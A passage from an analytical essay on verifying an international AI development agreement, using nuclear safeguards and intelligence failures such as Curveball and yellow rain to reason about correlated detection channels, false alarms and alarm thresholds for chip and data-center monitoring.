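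For most countries, the plan begins with an acquisition path analysis. Specialists list the technically plausible ways the country could obtain material for a nuclear weapon and break each into steps. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a country with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The country could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at an undeclared facility, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and then secretly separate the plutonium. The agency sets a separate objective for detecting each step.

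A cheater has to complete all four steps, so the formula for independent channels can also apply to steps. If the agency had only a 30% chance of noticing each step, it would have a 76% chance of noticing at least one.

However, a cheater can choose between paths, and Baker and colleagues argue that a rational one will pick the violation least likely to be detected. The system as a whole is then only about as good as its coverage of that violation. If a forbidden training run has a 95% chance of detection in a declared data center and 54% in a secret one, the verifier should count on 54%, and extra meters in the declared data centers will not improve it. The paper allows for exceptions, since the least visible path may cost too much or the cheater may combine small violations of several kinds.

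The IAEA watches some paths more closely than others. Bytchkov and Cooley report that it treats a path as plausible if the country could use it to acquire roughly enough material for a bomb within five years, and that it ranks its objectives partly by how many paths each one covers. In an AI agreement, chip acquisition would rank high by that criterion because every large secret data center needs chips.

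A group of specialists for each country then compares three kinds of information: what the country reports, what inspectors and their instruments find, and what the IAEA learns from public sources or other governments. Countries' reports include roughly 700,000 entries in nuclear material accounts each year. The specialists look for inconsistencies. For example, they match one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, and compare the particles that inspectors wipe from surfaces with the processes the country has declared. They also check stocks of depleted uranium against a directory of radiotherapy centers, because some medical equipment uses it as shielding.

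Tips from other governments make up a very small part of this information, and the agency has found some of them not credible. But they matter a great deal for detecting undeclared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* divides the search into two steps, finding grounds for suspicion and then resolving it, and says intelligence tips appear irreplaceable for the first. Like the early clues in the case of the province, a tip need not prove anything if it makes an undeclared facility likely enough to justify a closer look.

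The agency does not reduce all this to one number. For declared sites, it aims for detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared activities, according to the IAEA document, plans will specify the level of effort only in "more general terms". Each year the agency decides whether a country has kept its obligations. It reaches a favorable conclusion if it has completed the necessary checks, followed up every anomaly and found no sign of a serious problem. Because that conclusion rests on finding no sign of a violation, it is only as strong as the chance that the checks would have exposed one.

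### Objections to the IAEA's judgments

When the agency described the concept to its member states in 2013, it received what the safeguards lawyer Laura Rockwood called a "decidedly vitriolic response". Russia, one of the main critics, asked whether information from third parties would make the system biased and subjective (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). Russia had also complained of double standards, according to an earlier Carnegie Endowment commentary (2012). The agency had been hard on Iran for failing to report nuclear activities, but in 2005 it did not find South Korea non-compliant for failing to report that it had enriched uranium with a laser. Some Western experts agreed in principle, though many considered Iran's record of deception far worse. According to the commentary, the South Korean case also had little to do with the state-level method itself.

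Bytchkov and Cooley raise more specific problems. The results of a path analysis depend on each group's judgment of what a country can do and how long it would need to develop a missing capability. Critics question whether the agency can objectively assess some other factors that shape a plan, such as how well a country cooperates. The plans are internal documents that even the country concerned cannot see, and nobody outside the agency has assessed how well they work.

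The IAEA replies that path analysis is a technical exercise that involves no judgment about a country's intentions. It also says that its specialists use structured methods to limit bias, and that their reports go through several layers of internal review. Leaving out intentions removes the most political part of the prior. But specialists who underestimate a country's engineers may still dismiss a real path as too slow, and internal review won't reassure a government that distrusts the agency. Publishing the plans in full would answer the complaint about secrecy, but it would also show a cheater which steps receive the least attention.

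The parties to an AI agreement would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse, since the United States and China would start with very different priors about each other. They could settle part of it beforehand, for instance by agreeing that the unexplained loss of a certain number of chips entitles the other side to an inspection. They could not do the same for an informant's report, because its weight depends on who the informant is, and the side that received the report may refuse to say.

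## When do the sources fail together?

Four weak channels had about a 90% chance of finding a secret data center within three years, but only on the assumption that they were independent. This assumption can fail in four ways:

- One security effort defeats several channels.
- One channel directs another, for example when inspectors visit only the sites that satellite analysts have picked out.
- Reports that seem separate trace back to one origin.
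- Analysts who share a belief misread the evidence from every channel in the same way.

Security efforts and badly directed inspections mostly lead to missed violations. Common origins and shared beliefs can also make weak evidence look strong, which may lead a verifier to accuse an innocent party.

### One security effort against every channel

A government hiding a data center would probably put one security service in charge of the whole project. If that service does its work well, satellites, informants, inspectors and foreign spies may all miss the project for the same reason, a problem engineers call common-cause failure.

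In the earlier example, challenge inspections had a 20% chance of finding the data center in a given year, whistleblowers 15%, satellites 10% and intelligence agencies 25%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the violator's security defeats all four for the whole project. To isolate the effect of dependence, we keep each source's average chance the same as before. Inspections have no chance in 30% of cases, so to average 20%, their chance in the other 70% must be 20%/0.7, or 28.6%. The same division gives 21.4% for whistleblowers, 14.3% for satellites and 35.7% for intelligence agencies.

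When the security is not good enough to stop them, the chance that all four miss the data center in a given year is

0.714 × 0.786 × 0.857 × 0.643 = 0.309

The chance that they miss it three years running is 0.309³, or 3%, so they find it 97% of the time. In the remaining 30% of cases they never find it. The overall chance of detection within three years is therefore

0.70 × 97% + 0.30 × 0% = 68%

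More time or better instruments can push the 97% toward 100%, but the total can never exceed 70%. The result depends heavily on the assumed 30%, which nobody has measured:

| Chance that security defeats all four channels | Detection within one year | Detection within three years | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent channels) | 54% | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 84% | 90% |
| 30% | 48% | 68% | 70% |
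| 50% | 42% | 50% | 50% |

Dependence between channels makes little difference in the first year, so a verifier could easily overlook it. The difference grows because badly protected projects are found early, and a growing share of those still hidden are well protected. With independent channels, a project that has stayed hidden always has a 54% chance of being found in the next year. With a 30% chance of a common-cause failure, that chance is 48% in the first year, 29% in the second and 13% in the third.

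Adding a channel with the same weaknesses as the existing ones helps very little. Suppose the verifier adds a fifth channel that also has an average 15% chance of detecting a violation each year. If the security effort that defeats the other channels also defeats this one, the chance of detection over three years rises from 68% to 69%. If the new channel works as well against good security as against bad, the chance rises to 80%. A verifier with money for one more channel should therefore prefer a mediocre one with different weaknesses to a good one with the same weaknesses.

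A clean record is also less reassuring when channels can fail together. If the channels were independent, a government that initially saw a 20% chance of a secret data center could lower that estimate to about 2% after three years without a finding. With the 30% chance of a common-cause failure, it could lower the estimate only to about 7%, and further clean years would hardly change that.

Assuming that good security works perfectly forever is somewhat pessimistic, because people make mistakes, and a fire or a defection can expose even a careful project. If such events gave the verifier a 10% chance each year of finding a well-protected data center, the overall chance of detection over three years would be about 76%. That chance would then have no strict ceiling below 100%, but the last few percentage points would take many years to gain.

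### When one channel directs another

Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they need leads. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq relied on Iraq itself for those leads. They visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year, but the declared facilities they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne 1992). Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the Gulf War, said that Iraq had done most of its secret development work in an area of Tuwaitha that these inspectors had never entered, in remarks quoted by the Washington Institute, a think tank. According to a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard 1990), the IAEA announced in November 1990 that it could account for all the material under its safeguards, but this covered only what Iraq had declared.

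Iraq's declarations determined where the inspectors went, so inspections were not an independent check for undeclared work. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission, American intelligence analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program either, and in November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one.

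Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blames part of the failure on most governments' belief that countries that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep their promises. Because of that belief, governments asked inspectors only to check declared material. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, thinks the agency would have learned more about Iraq's intentions if it could have combined fuller declarations with public information and tips from other governments.

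Inspectors did much better in 1991, when the Security Council gave them far wider access and governments began to share intelligence. Thorne, who led one of the missions, describes how inspectors combined this intelligence with their own findings. The first team found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment, but no proof of a secret program. However, a site called Tarmiya had a huge electricity supply that did not fit its declared purpose of making transformers. As soon as the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Experts who had worked on uranium enrichment for the American atomic bomb studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be magnets for the same enrichment method, and the second team photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying such equipment away. In July, Iraq declared three enrichment methods and almost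 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

These channels also depended on one another, but in a useful way. Suppose that a secret data center occupies one of 1,000 large buildings and that inspectors can visit ten. If they choose at random, they have a 1% chance of visiting the data center. If they choose from a satellite analysts' list of 20 suspicious buildings, and the list has a 50% chance of including the data center, their chance rises to 25%. But even if they could visit all 20 buildings and never missed a violation, they would find the data center only 50% of the time. A verifier who treated the images and the inspections as independent channels, each with a 50% chance of success, would wrongly expect 75%.

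Directing inspectors is still much better than letting them search without guidance. The verifier just has to calculate the chance of detection for the whole sequence, from the image to the visit, and should reserve some visits for leads from other sources, such as customs records or whistleblowers.

### Many reports from one origin

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and they attributed the claim about the facilities to several sources. The commission's *Case Study* found that almost all the information had come from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed "Curveball". Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports, which it had received through a foreign intelligence service. Three other people provided one report each. American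 officials had already identified one of the three as a fabricator, but the agency had failed to withdraw his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his story after the war.

Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no mobile weapons facilities, and in May 2004 the CIA declared Curveball's reports fabricated. According to the National Security Archive, both major American inquiries traced the biological weapons claim in Colin Powell's UN speech mainly to Curveball.

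A simple model shows why the number of reports should have mattered so little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an informant is a fabricator, who would report a violation whether or not one existed. An honest informant would report one if, and only if, it existed. A report is then certain if there is a violation and has a 20% probability if there is none, so its likelihood ratio is 1/0.2, or 5. An analyst who started with a 2% probability of a violation should raise it to 9% after one report and leave it there even after a hundred from the same person. If the analyst mistook four of those reports for independent confirmations, the combined ratio would be 5⁴, or 625, and the probability would rise to 93%.

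British intelligence had a similar problem. A review led by Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that two main sources had supplied more than 80% of the human intelligence reports that materially influenced assessments of Iraqi concealment. According to the Arms Control Association, the review criticized British intelligence for relying too much on sources it had not properly checked.

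People can also become less careful when they believe other evidence supports a source. In the fall of 2002, a CIA division chief heard from a foreign official that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed the warning on but thought it was unimportant because he assumed the agencies had other evidence.

Secrecy makes common origins hard to spot. The foreign intelligence service would not let American officials question Curveball, and within the CIA some analysts saw only the reports on their own subject. Analysts who used one source's reports on chemical weapons did not know that he had also reported on missiles, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, which was suspicious because his country kept such programs strictly apart. An international body checking an AI agreement could easily receive tips from two governments without learning that both came from the same engineer. The governments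 could prevent this without revealing the engineer's name by letting a small, trusted group compare the origins of their reports and tell the verifier how many separate sources there were.

### When analysts share a belief

The failure to find Iraq's program before 1991 contributed to the false alarm of 2002 because it led analysts to expect Iraq to be good at hiding things. The commission considered their suspicion reasonable, given what Iraq had done, but found that it had become a presumption that almost no evidence could overturn.

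For example, satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile facilities used. Analysts dismissed this and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by United Nations inspectors showed that the facilities were well hidden. But if finding the facilities would have been evidence for a weapons program, failing to find them was at least weak evidence against one, so analysts could not treat both outcomes as confirmation.

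The belief also linked conclusions that should have been separate. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence about biological weapons. Curveball's stories about biological weapons thus helped to support the claim about chemical weapons.

Suspicion then affected what the satellites photographed. In March 2002 the United States began taking many more pictures of suspected weapons sites. Analysts noticed more tanker trucks of a kind that Iraq had once used for chemical weapons, and concluded that shipments had increased. According to *Case Study*, at least part of the apparent increase may have come from the extra pictures. The analysts then inferred that the trucks carried chemical weapons, that Iraq's army therefore already had such weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have resumed making them. If each inference had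 an 80% chance of being right given the one before, all three would have had only about a 51% chance of being right. The commission complained that the analysts had not carried the uncertainty forward from one step to the next.

The IAEA's inspectors got the nuclear question right. On March 7, 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program in 247 inspections at 147 sites. Baute credits staff from many countries who worked without preconceived conclusions, and more than one expert on each sensitive subject. He is praising an office he directed, but the American investigators who later searched Iraq also concluded that it had not tried to rebuild the program. The inspectors had an advantage over distant analysts because they could visit the sites. There were no inspections between the end of 1998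 and November 2002, so nobody could check a defector's story on the ground during those years.

### How independent are the six layers?

Baker and colleagues call their six verification layers "largely independent". This is a claim about redundancy, and it does not establish conditional independence. Two smoke detectors are redundant, but one fault can disable both if they share a power supply. The paper's threat model includes a possible common cause of failure, a government that gets chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to work together against the verifier.

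The table shows what the layers have in common. The entries are a reading of the paper's descriptions, not a classification that it gives.

| Layer | Depends on the makers of the AI chips? | Needs separate trusted computers? | Needs the host's cooperation? | Depends on staff disclosing something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Network taps | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
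| Analog sensors | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower programs | No | No | Largely | Yes |
| Interviews | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| National intelligence | No | No | No | Partly |

**Suppliers and trusted hardware.** The chips' security features depend entirely on the companies that design and manufacture the chips. A design flaw is present in every copy, and manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware after production. Such flaws are common. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. The verifier can avoid much of this problem with network taps and sensors by buying them from suppliers it trusts. But the most capable taps would require changes to equipment that may be packaged with the chips. The verifier may also want to rerun declared work on the same type of chip that the host uses, which would have the same hidden flaws.

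The taps and the sensors also both depend on trusted computers to analyze their data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". If someone compromised the computers, both layers could fail even if the devices themselves had no fault. Baker and colleagues recommend giving all parties identical devices, so that everyone can examine the design. That makes hidden spying functions less likely, but one overlooked flaw would affect every site. Using two designs from different suppliers would reduce this risk but cost more.

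**Undeclared data centers.** The technical layers overlap most in the search for secret sites, where they all rely on tracking chips from the factory because sensors can't monitor a building until someone installs them there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to locate chips, physical inspection and remote checks by the chips themselves, and both require a secure supply chain. Chips that refuse to do forbidden work could help, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they are only a partial backup. Someone would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older data centers, probably with the help of human sources and satellites.

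**Control by the host.** Only intelligence agencies can work fully without the host government's cooperation, so a government could stop or weaken the other five layers at once. The verifier would notice if the government expelled inspectors or removed the sensors. Such a refusal is itself evidence, and the parties can agree in advance to treat it as a violation. A government that appears to cooperate while it interferes is harder to deal with.

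**Staff.** Whistleblower programs, interviews and human spies all depend on what a project's staff know and are willing to reveal. If the staff are few, loyal or frightened, all three become less effective. Replacing engineers with AI systems would have a similar effect because it would leave fewer people who could talk. Intelligence agencies are less affected because they can also intercept messages and penetrate computer networks.

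There are nevertheless good reasons to expect technical and human channels to fail differently. Fear of prison can silence a whistleblower without affecting a sensor, and a chip flaw that disables a sensor doesn't stop a whistleblower from reporting. A government that tampers with technical equipment also needs people to do it, and any of them could talk, so an attempt to defeat one channel can make another more likely to reveal the violation. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip design, and that the change would leave a paper trail with several levels of approval.

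Disabling sensors can help a violator even if it involves extra people who might blow the whistle. Suppose that sensors have a 50% chance of exposing a violation and whistleblowers have a 15% chance, for a combined 58% if they are independent. If the violator disabled the sensors, but the extra people involved raised the whistleblowers' chance to 25%, the overall chance of exposure would fall from 58% to 25%. Without the extra people, it would have fallen to 15%.

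It would be safer to treat the six layers as about three groups: the technical layers, the two personnel programs that need the host's cooperation, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of finding a violation and all six were independent, the chance of at least one finding it would be 88%. If the layers within each group always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 66%. The true figure is probably between these two, but it could be below 66% if one security effort defeated several groups at once.

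### Measuring dependence

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs, followed by tests in which skilled teams try to defeat the equipment. Such tests usually examine one mechanism at a time. To measure how often sources fail together, the organizers would have to test several sources on the same cases and record which cases each one missed.

Suppose that referees stage 100 mock violations at cooperating sites. Satellite analysts and supply-chain investigators look for them without sharing what they find. The analysts miss 60 and the investigators miss 50. If the two channels were independent, about 30 violations would escape both. If 42 escape both instead, the investigators have missed 70% of the violations that the analysts missed but only 20% of those that the analysts found. The usual formula, which assumes independence, would then put the combined chance of detection at 70%, when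 the true figure was 58%.

When every channel misses the same site, the cause may be its security, or the site may be small and hard to find. The referees could measure the effect of security by staging similar violations in pairs, one with ordinary protection and one with a team assigned to hide it from every channel. They should also record when each case is found. If discoveries nearly stop while many cases remain hidden, the remaining cases probably share something that defeats all the channels.

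Detecting a rare common cause of failure would take many trials. If security defeated every channel in 5% of cases, 20 trials would have a 36% chance of including no such case. Exercises can therefore expose a serious dependence in fairly few trials, but they cannot easily show that there is none.

A referee could test the analysts by sending the same invented report through two agencies and checking whether they recognize the common origin. It could also give two groups of analysts the same satellite images and tell only one group that the sites are under suspicion. If that group finds many more violations at innocent sites, its members are partly reporting what they expected to see. The referee would have to keep a record of every invented report and remove the reports from every database after the test. Otherwise, an invented report could later be used as evidence, as the known fabricator's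 report was in American assessments of Iraq.

Whistleblowing is the hardest source to test. Employees in an exercise know they won't go to prison for speaking, and a government whose security service takes part in a mock violation has good reason to hold back its best methods. Trials could show whether a reporting channel works and whether staff know how to use it, but not how many would dare to report their own government.

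## How many false alarms can an agreement bear?

Suppose a verifier screens 2,000 sites once a year, and one of them is violating the agreement. The screening catches 80% of violations and sets off an alarm at 1% of innocent sites. Each year it will produce, on average, about 20 false alarms (1% of 1,999) and 0.8 real ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore about 4% (0.8/20.8).

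In the earlier example of 1,000 data centers, 25% of alarms were real, even though the false alarm rate was five times as high as it is here. The share was larger because 1 site in 50 was cheating, compared with only 1 in 2,000 here. If an agreement is working, violations should be rare, so most alarms will be false even when the instruments are good.

### Moving the alarm threshold

A power meter gives a number, and the verifier has to decide how unusual the number must be before it counts as an alarm. To see how quickly one kind of error replaces the other, suppose that readings at innocent sites follow a bell curve. Readings at violating sites follow the same curve, shifted upward just far enough to match the figures above. The verifier could then choose among thresholds such as these:

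| False alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 100 | 1% |
| 1% | 80% | 20 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 2 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 29% | 0.2 | 59% |

The strictest threshold would produce only one false alarm every five years, but it would miss about seven in ten violations, and two in five of its alarms would still be false.

### Second checks and extra channels

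A second check of the flagged sites works better than a stricter threshold. Suppose the second check is independent of the first, catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. Of the 20 innocent sites with alarms, about one would fail it too. The violator would fail both checks 80% × 80%, or 64%, of the time. A site that fails both therefore has a 0.64/1.64, or about 39%, chance of being in violation. Together, the two checks catch more violations than the 0.1% threshold in the table and produce half as many false alarms. The verifier can use a slow, expensive second check because only about 21 sites need it.

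Huber relies on this method in the search for warheads on Starlink satellites, where the first check would wrongly flag about eight of the 7,852. An inspector satellite would then move closer to each flagged satellite, to within about half a kilometer, and look for gamma rays that only a warhead should give off. Looking for a different signal helps because a second check adds little if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

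Adding channels can also make the problem worse. The formula for the chance that at least one channel detects a violation leaves out false alarms, which accumulate in the same way. Suppose that six independent channels each have a 30% chance of catching a violation and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent site. The result depends on how many of them must agree before the verifier acts:

| Alarms required | Violations caught | False alarms among 1,999 innocent sites | Chance that the site is in violation |
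|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of six | 88% | 117 | Under 1% |
| At least two | 58% | 3 | 17% |
| At least three | 26% | 0.04 | 87% |

If an alarm from any one channel is enough, six channels produce nearly six times as many false alarms as one. Counting alarms is cruder than combining likelihood ratios, because it gives a vague tip the same weight as a missing shipment of chips.

False alarms also accumulate over time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip and tested whether software could detect undeclared work from the current. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

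One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, so this figure is only a warning about scale. A verifier would have no reason to act on an alarm from a single chip. A large training run occupies thousands of chips, so the verifier could wait until hundreds of monitors went off together. That would remove most random errors, but not those with a common cause, such as a software update that changes how every chip in the building draws power.

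### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how likely a violation was to begin with and on how much harm each kind of error does. Call the harm from acting against an innocent party C_F, and the harm from failing to act against a violator C_M. The verifier should act when

likelihood ratio > (probability of no violation / probability of a violation) × (C_F / C_M)

The probabilities on the right are from before the evidence came in. Equivalently, the verifier should act once the updated probability of a violation exceeds C_F / (C_F + C_M).

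In the example of 2,000 sites, the odds are 1,999 to 1 against a violation at any given site. If a needless visit does a thousandth as much harm as a missed violation, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 is enough to justify a visit. The first alarm has a ratio of 80 (80% divided by 1%), so the verifier should visit. If a wrongful public accusation does half as much harm as a missed violation, the required ratio is about 1,000. The first alarm alone is not enough to justify an accusation, but the two checks together are, with a ratio of 80 × 16, or 1,280. If a wrongful accusation does as much harm as a missed violation, the required ratio is about 2,000, and even both checks together are not enough.

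The parties will probably disagree about how serious these harms are. A government that sees superintelligence as an extinction risk may accept hundreds of needless inspections to avoid missing one violation, while a company with valuable secrets may object to even one needless inspection.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the parties respond to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which a country can resume development if it learns that its rival has secretly advanced. In the model, every such finding is true. In practice, a false finding could restart a race between two countries that were both complying.

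Suppose the screening produces 20 false alarms a year for ten years. For the agreement to have a 90% chance of surviving all 200, each can have at most about a 1 in 1,900 chance of ending it. If a second check reduces the number to one a year, that limit rises to about 1 in 100. An agreement can therefore survive many false alarms, but only if the parties settle nearly all of them quietly before they become crises.

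Some designs would make a crisis more dangerous. Plan A would have each side build data centers within its rival's reach. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this could lead to the data centers' rapid destruction during a false alarm.

### False alarm rates in nuclear safeguards

When the IAEA tests whether nuclear material is missing from a country's accounts, it generally sets the probability of a false alarm low, for example at 1%. It says it does this to limit the number of false anomalies its staff must investigate. This rate applies to each test, so an agency that runs 2,000 tests a year should still expect about 20 false alarms.

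A cheater can exploit a fixed limit on false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) describes a way to monitor naval reactors by detecting antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit. The host may vary the distance between the reactor and the detector, which hides how much power the reactor produces. But because inspectors have to keep false alarms below 5%, the host can choose an arrangement that forces them to set the alarm threshold as high as possible, which lowers the probability of detection. To address this, the paper calculates the detection probability for the host's best strategy and requires it to be high enough even then.

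Kimpson found a similar weakness in the chip monitor. Its threshold is the level that 5% of readings exceed while the chip does declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of declared work, the threshold rose enough that the monitor entirely missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work. The monitor raised no extra false alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign of the problem. They would need to watch the chip closely while recording its normal behavior, and later test the monitor with training runs that are just as hard to detect.

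### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins against villages and resistance fighters in Laos and Cambodia. Government reports listed about 400 alleged attacks. Refugees from the Hmong, an ethnic group in the highlands of Laos, described a yellow rain falling from aircraft and handed over leaves with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding fungal toxins in samples from the sites and in the blood and urine of alleged victims.

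Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, conclude that none of this evidence held up. In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found it was mostly pollen. Two years later, researchers in Thailand, Meselson among them, saw a shower of feces from wild honeybees leave identical-looking spots. Interpreters had selected only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, so the interviewers were unlikely to hear from anyone who disagreed. An American army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found the toxins in none of them.

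A 1987 report by American military intelligence listed positive results for 24 of 146 people whom the Minnesota laboratory had tested as controls, a false alarm rate of 16%. The laboratory had reported toxins in nearly 40% of samples from alleged victims. If both figures are right, a positive result had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 and would raise a 10% probability of an attack to only 21%.

The United States never withdrew the charge, although its own field team reported in 1985 that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. Meselson helped develop the bee explanation, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but government laboratories in several countries found the pollen independently. The explanation still has critics. Hillmer and Yang (2017) objected to a popular radio program's treatment of the subject in *Ignorance as Bias*.

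The Soviet Union did have a huge secret biological weapons program at the time, in violation of a 1972 treaty. Meselson and Robinson know of no evidence that the program included these toxins. A party cleared of one charge may still be guilty of something else, so a false alarm is weak evidence of general good behavior.

### Novaya Zemlya

On August 16, 1997, seismographs recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests the year before. Two days after the tremor, the CIA said in a classified alert that Russia had probably tested a weapon (Smith, 1997, *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*). American diplomats complained in Washington and Moscow, and on August 27 the US government said publicly that the event had "explosive characteristics". Russia denied the charge and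 demanded an apology, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

The instruments had worked well. About an hour after the tremor, an international data center automatically located it under the sea. According to Ringdal (1997), Norwegian seismologists were certain "beyond doubt" that it was at least 100 kilometers from the test site. The seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) pointed out that the water there is about 400 meters deep, that an aftershock followed four hours later, and that the wave pattern looked like an earthquake's.

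A coincidence had misled the CIA. The Russians were carrying out weapons-related experiments at the site in mid-August, so a tremor nearby seemed consistent with a nuclear test. The agency also had to report quickly, before its analysts had examined all the data. According to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test. Even in November, an expert panel convened by the CIA's director would not say whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

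Some people cited the affair as evidence that nobody could verify the test ban. Richards and Kim drew the opposite conclusion, because such a small event had been so easy to locate. They thought the weak point was how the government evaluated technical advice. An AI agreement could have the same problem if officials had to interpret a monitor's readings before its engineers had finished checking them.

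### Kumchang-ri

American satellites had photographed tunneling at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, since 1989. Suspicion grew when analysts learned that the military construction crew there had also built the country's main nuclear complex, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. In August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that intelligence analysts believed North Korea was planning a secret reactor under the mountain. The Pentagon disputed the story, but the press largely ignored the denial, according to the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction*. Congress threatened to stop funding a 1994 agreement under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

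North Korea first demanded $300 million to let inspectors in. It dropped the demand in March 1999, and 14 American specialists spent three days at the site in May. They measured and filmed the tunnels, which were mostly bare rock, and found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there (US government report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*, 1999). The United States concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant and was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor. A second visit in May 2000 found nothing new.

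The visit probably saved the 1994 agreement's funding. But according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*, skeptics suspected that North Korea had removed equipment, because satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the inspectors arrived. This was hard to believe of a reactor in an unfinished tunnel, but it would be more plausible with AI chips, which a government could have moved many times over in the nine months between the newspaper story and the visit. Inspectors would then find only an empty hall with a large power supply, which its owner could claim was built for any purpose.

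### Innocent AI work that looks suspicious

Kimpson's monitor recognizes declared work and flags everything else. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings of normal behavior, the monitor raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When Kimpson instead left out the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, the monitor flagged every reading from that stage. It also raised an alarm almost constantly during computing unrelated to AI. A real data center serves many models to customers whose habits change, so its operator could easily forget to declare something harmless.

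Rerunning declared work can also produce innocent mismatches. Baker and colleagues explain that chips round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. In some models, the answer to one user's question also depends on which other questions the computer is processing at the same time. An honest company might therefore be unable to reproduce its own output exactly. It could prevent most of these mismatches by calculating with whole numbers and recording the random numbers it used and which questions it processed together, but the verifier would have to require this in advance.

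Outside declared data centers, the innocent explanations are more ordinary. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of electricity and cooling. A bankrupt importer may lose track of its chips. AI engineers move to new cities for better jobs.

The parties could reduce disputes by requiring operators to declare every workload, so that undeclared work would break the rules whatever its purpose. This would make the evidence clearer, but an operator who simply forgot to declare a workload would also be in violation. Kimpson recommends treating an alarm as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, which they investigate knowing that it may have a legitimate explanation.

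### From private query to formal finding

The rule for the best threshold gives each step of a graduated response its own minimum probability. The harms in this table are illustrative:

| Response | Harm if the party is innocent, compared with the harm of not responding to a violator | Minimum probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Focused investigation | 1 to 50 | 2% |
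| Challenge inspection | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Temporary shutdown | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Formal finding of a violation | 9 to 1 | 90% |

A formal finding requires such strong evidence because a verifier who doesn't make one can usually keep investigating. But waiting does more harm if the violator is close to a decisive advantage.

In the example of 2,000 sites, a site that sets off the first alarm has a 4% probability of violation, which justifies a query and a focused investigation. If the investigation is the second check described earlier, a site that fails it has a 39% probability of violation, which justifies a challenge inspection and perhaps a shutdown. If inspectors recognize 90% of violations and wrongly report 1% of innocent sites, a report of a violation raises the probability to 98%, and the verifier can issue a formal finding.

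Each year, this procedure would lead to about 21 queries and one or two challenge inspections. It would condemn an innocent site about once a century. A violator would have a 58% chance of failing all three checks in a given year, and a 92% chance of doing so at least once in three years if each year's results were independent.

Baker and colleagues, in an appendix on ambiguous findings, suggest that a permanent commission of experts from all parties could handle the queries, as in some arms control treaties. They also suggest that during a focused investigation, the verifier could inspect a larger random sample of chips or interview more staff. The extra burden would give the host a reason to keep its records in order.

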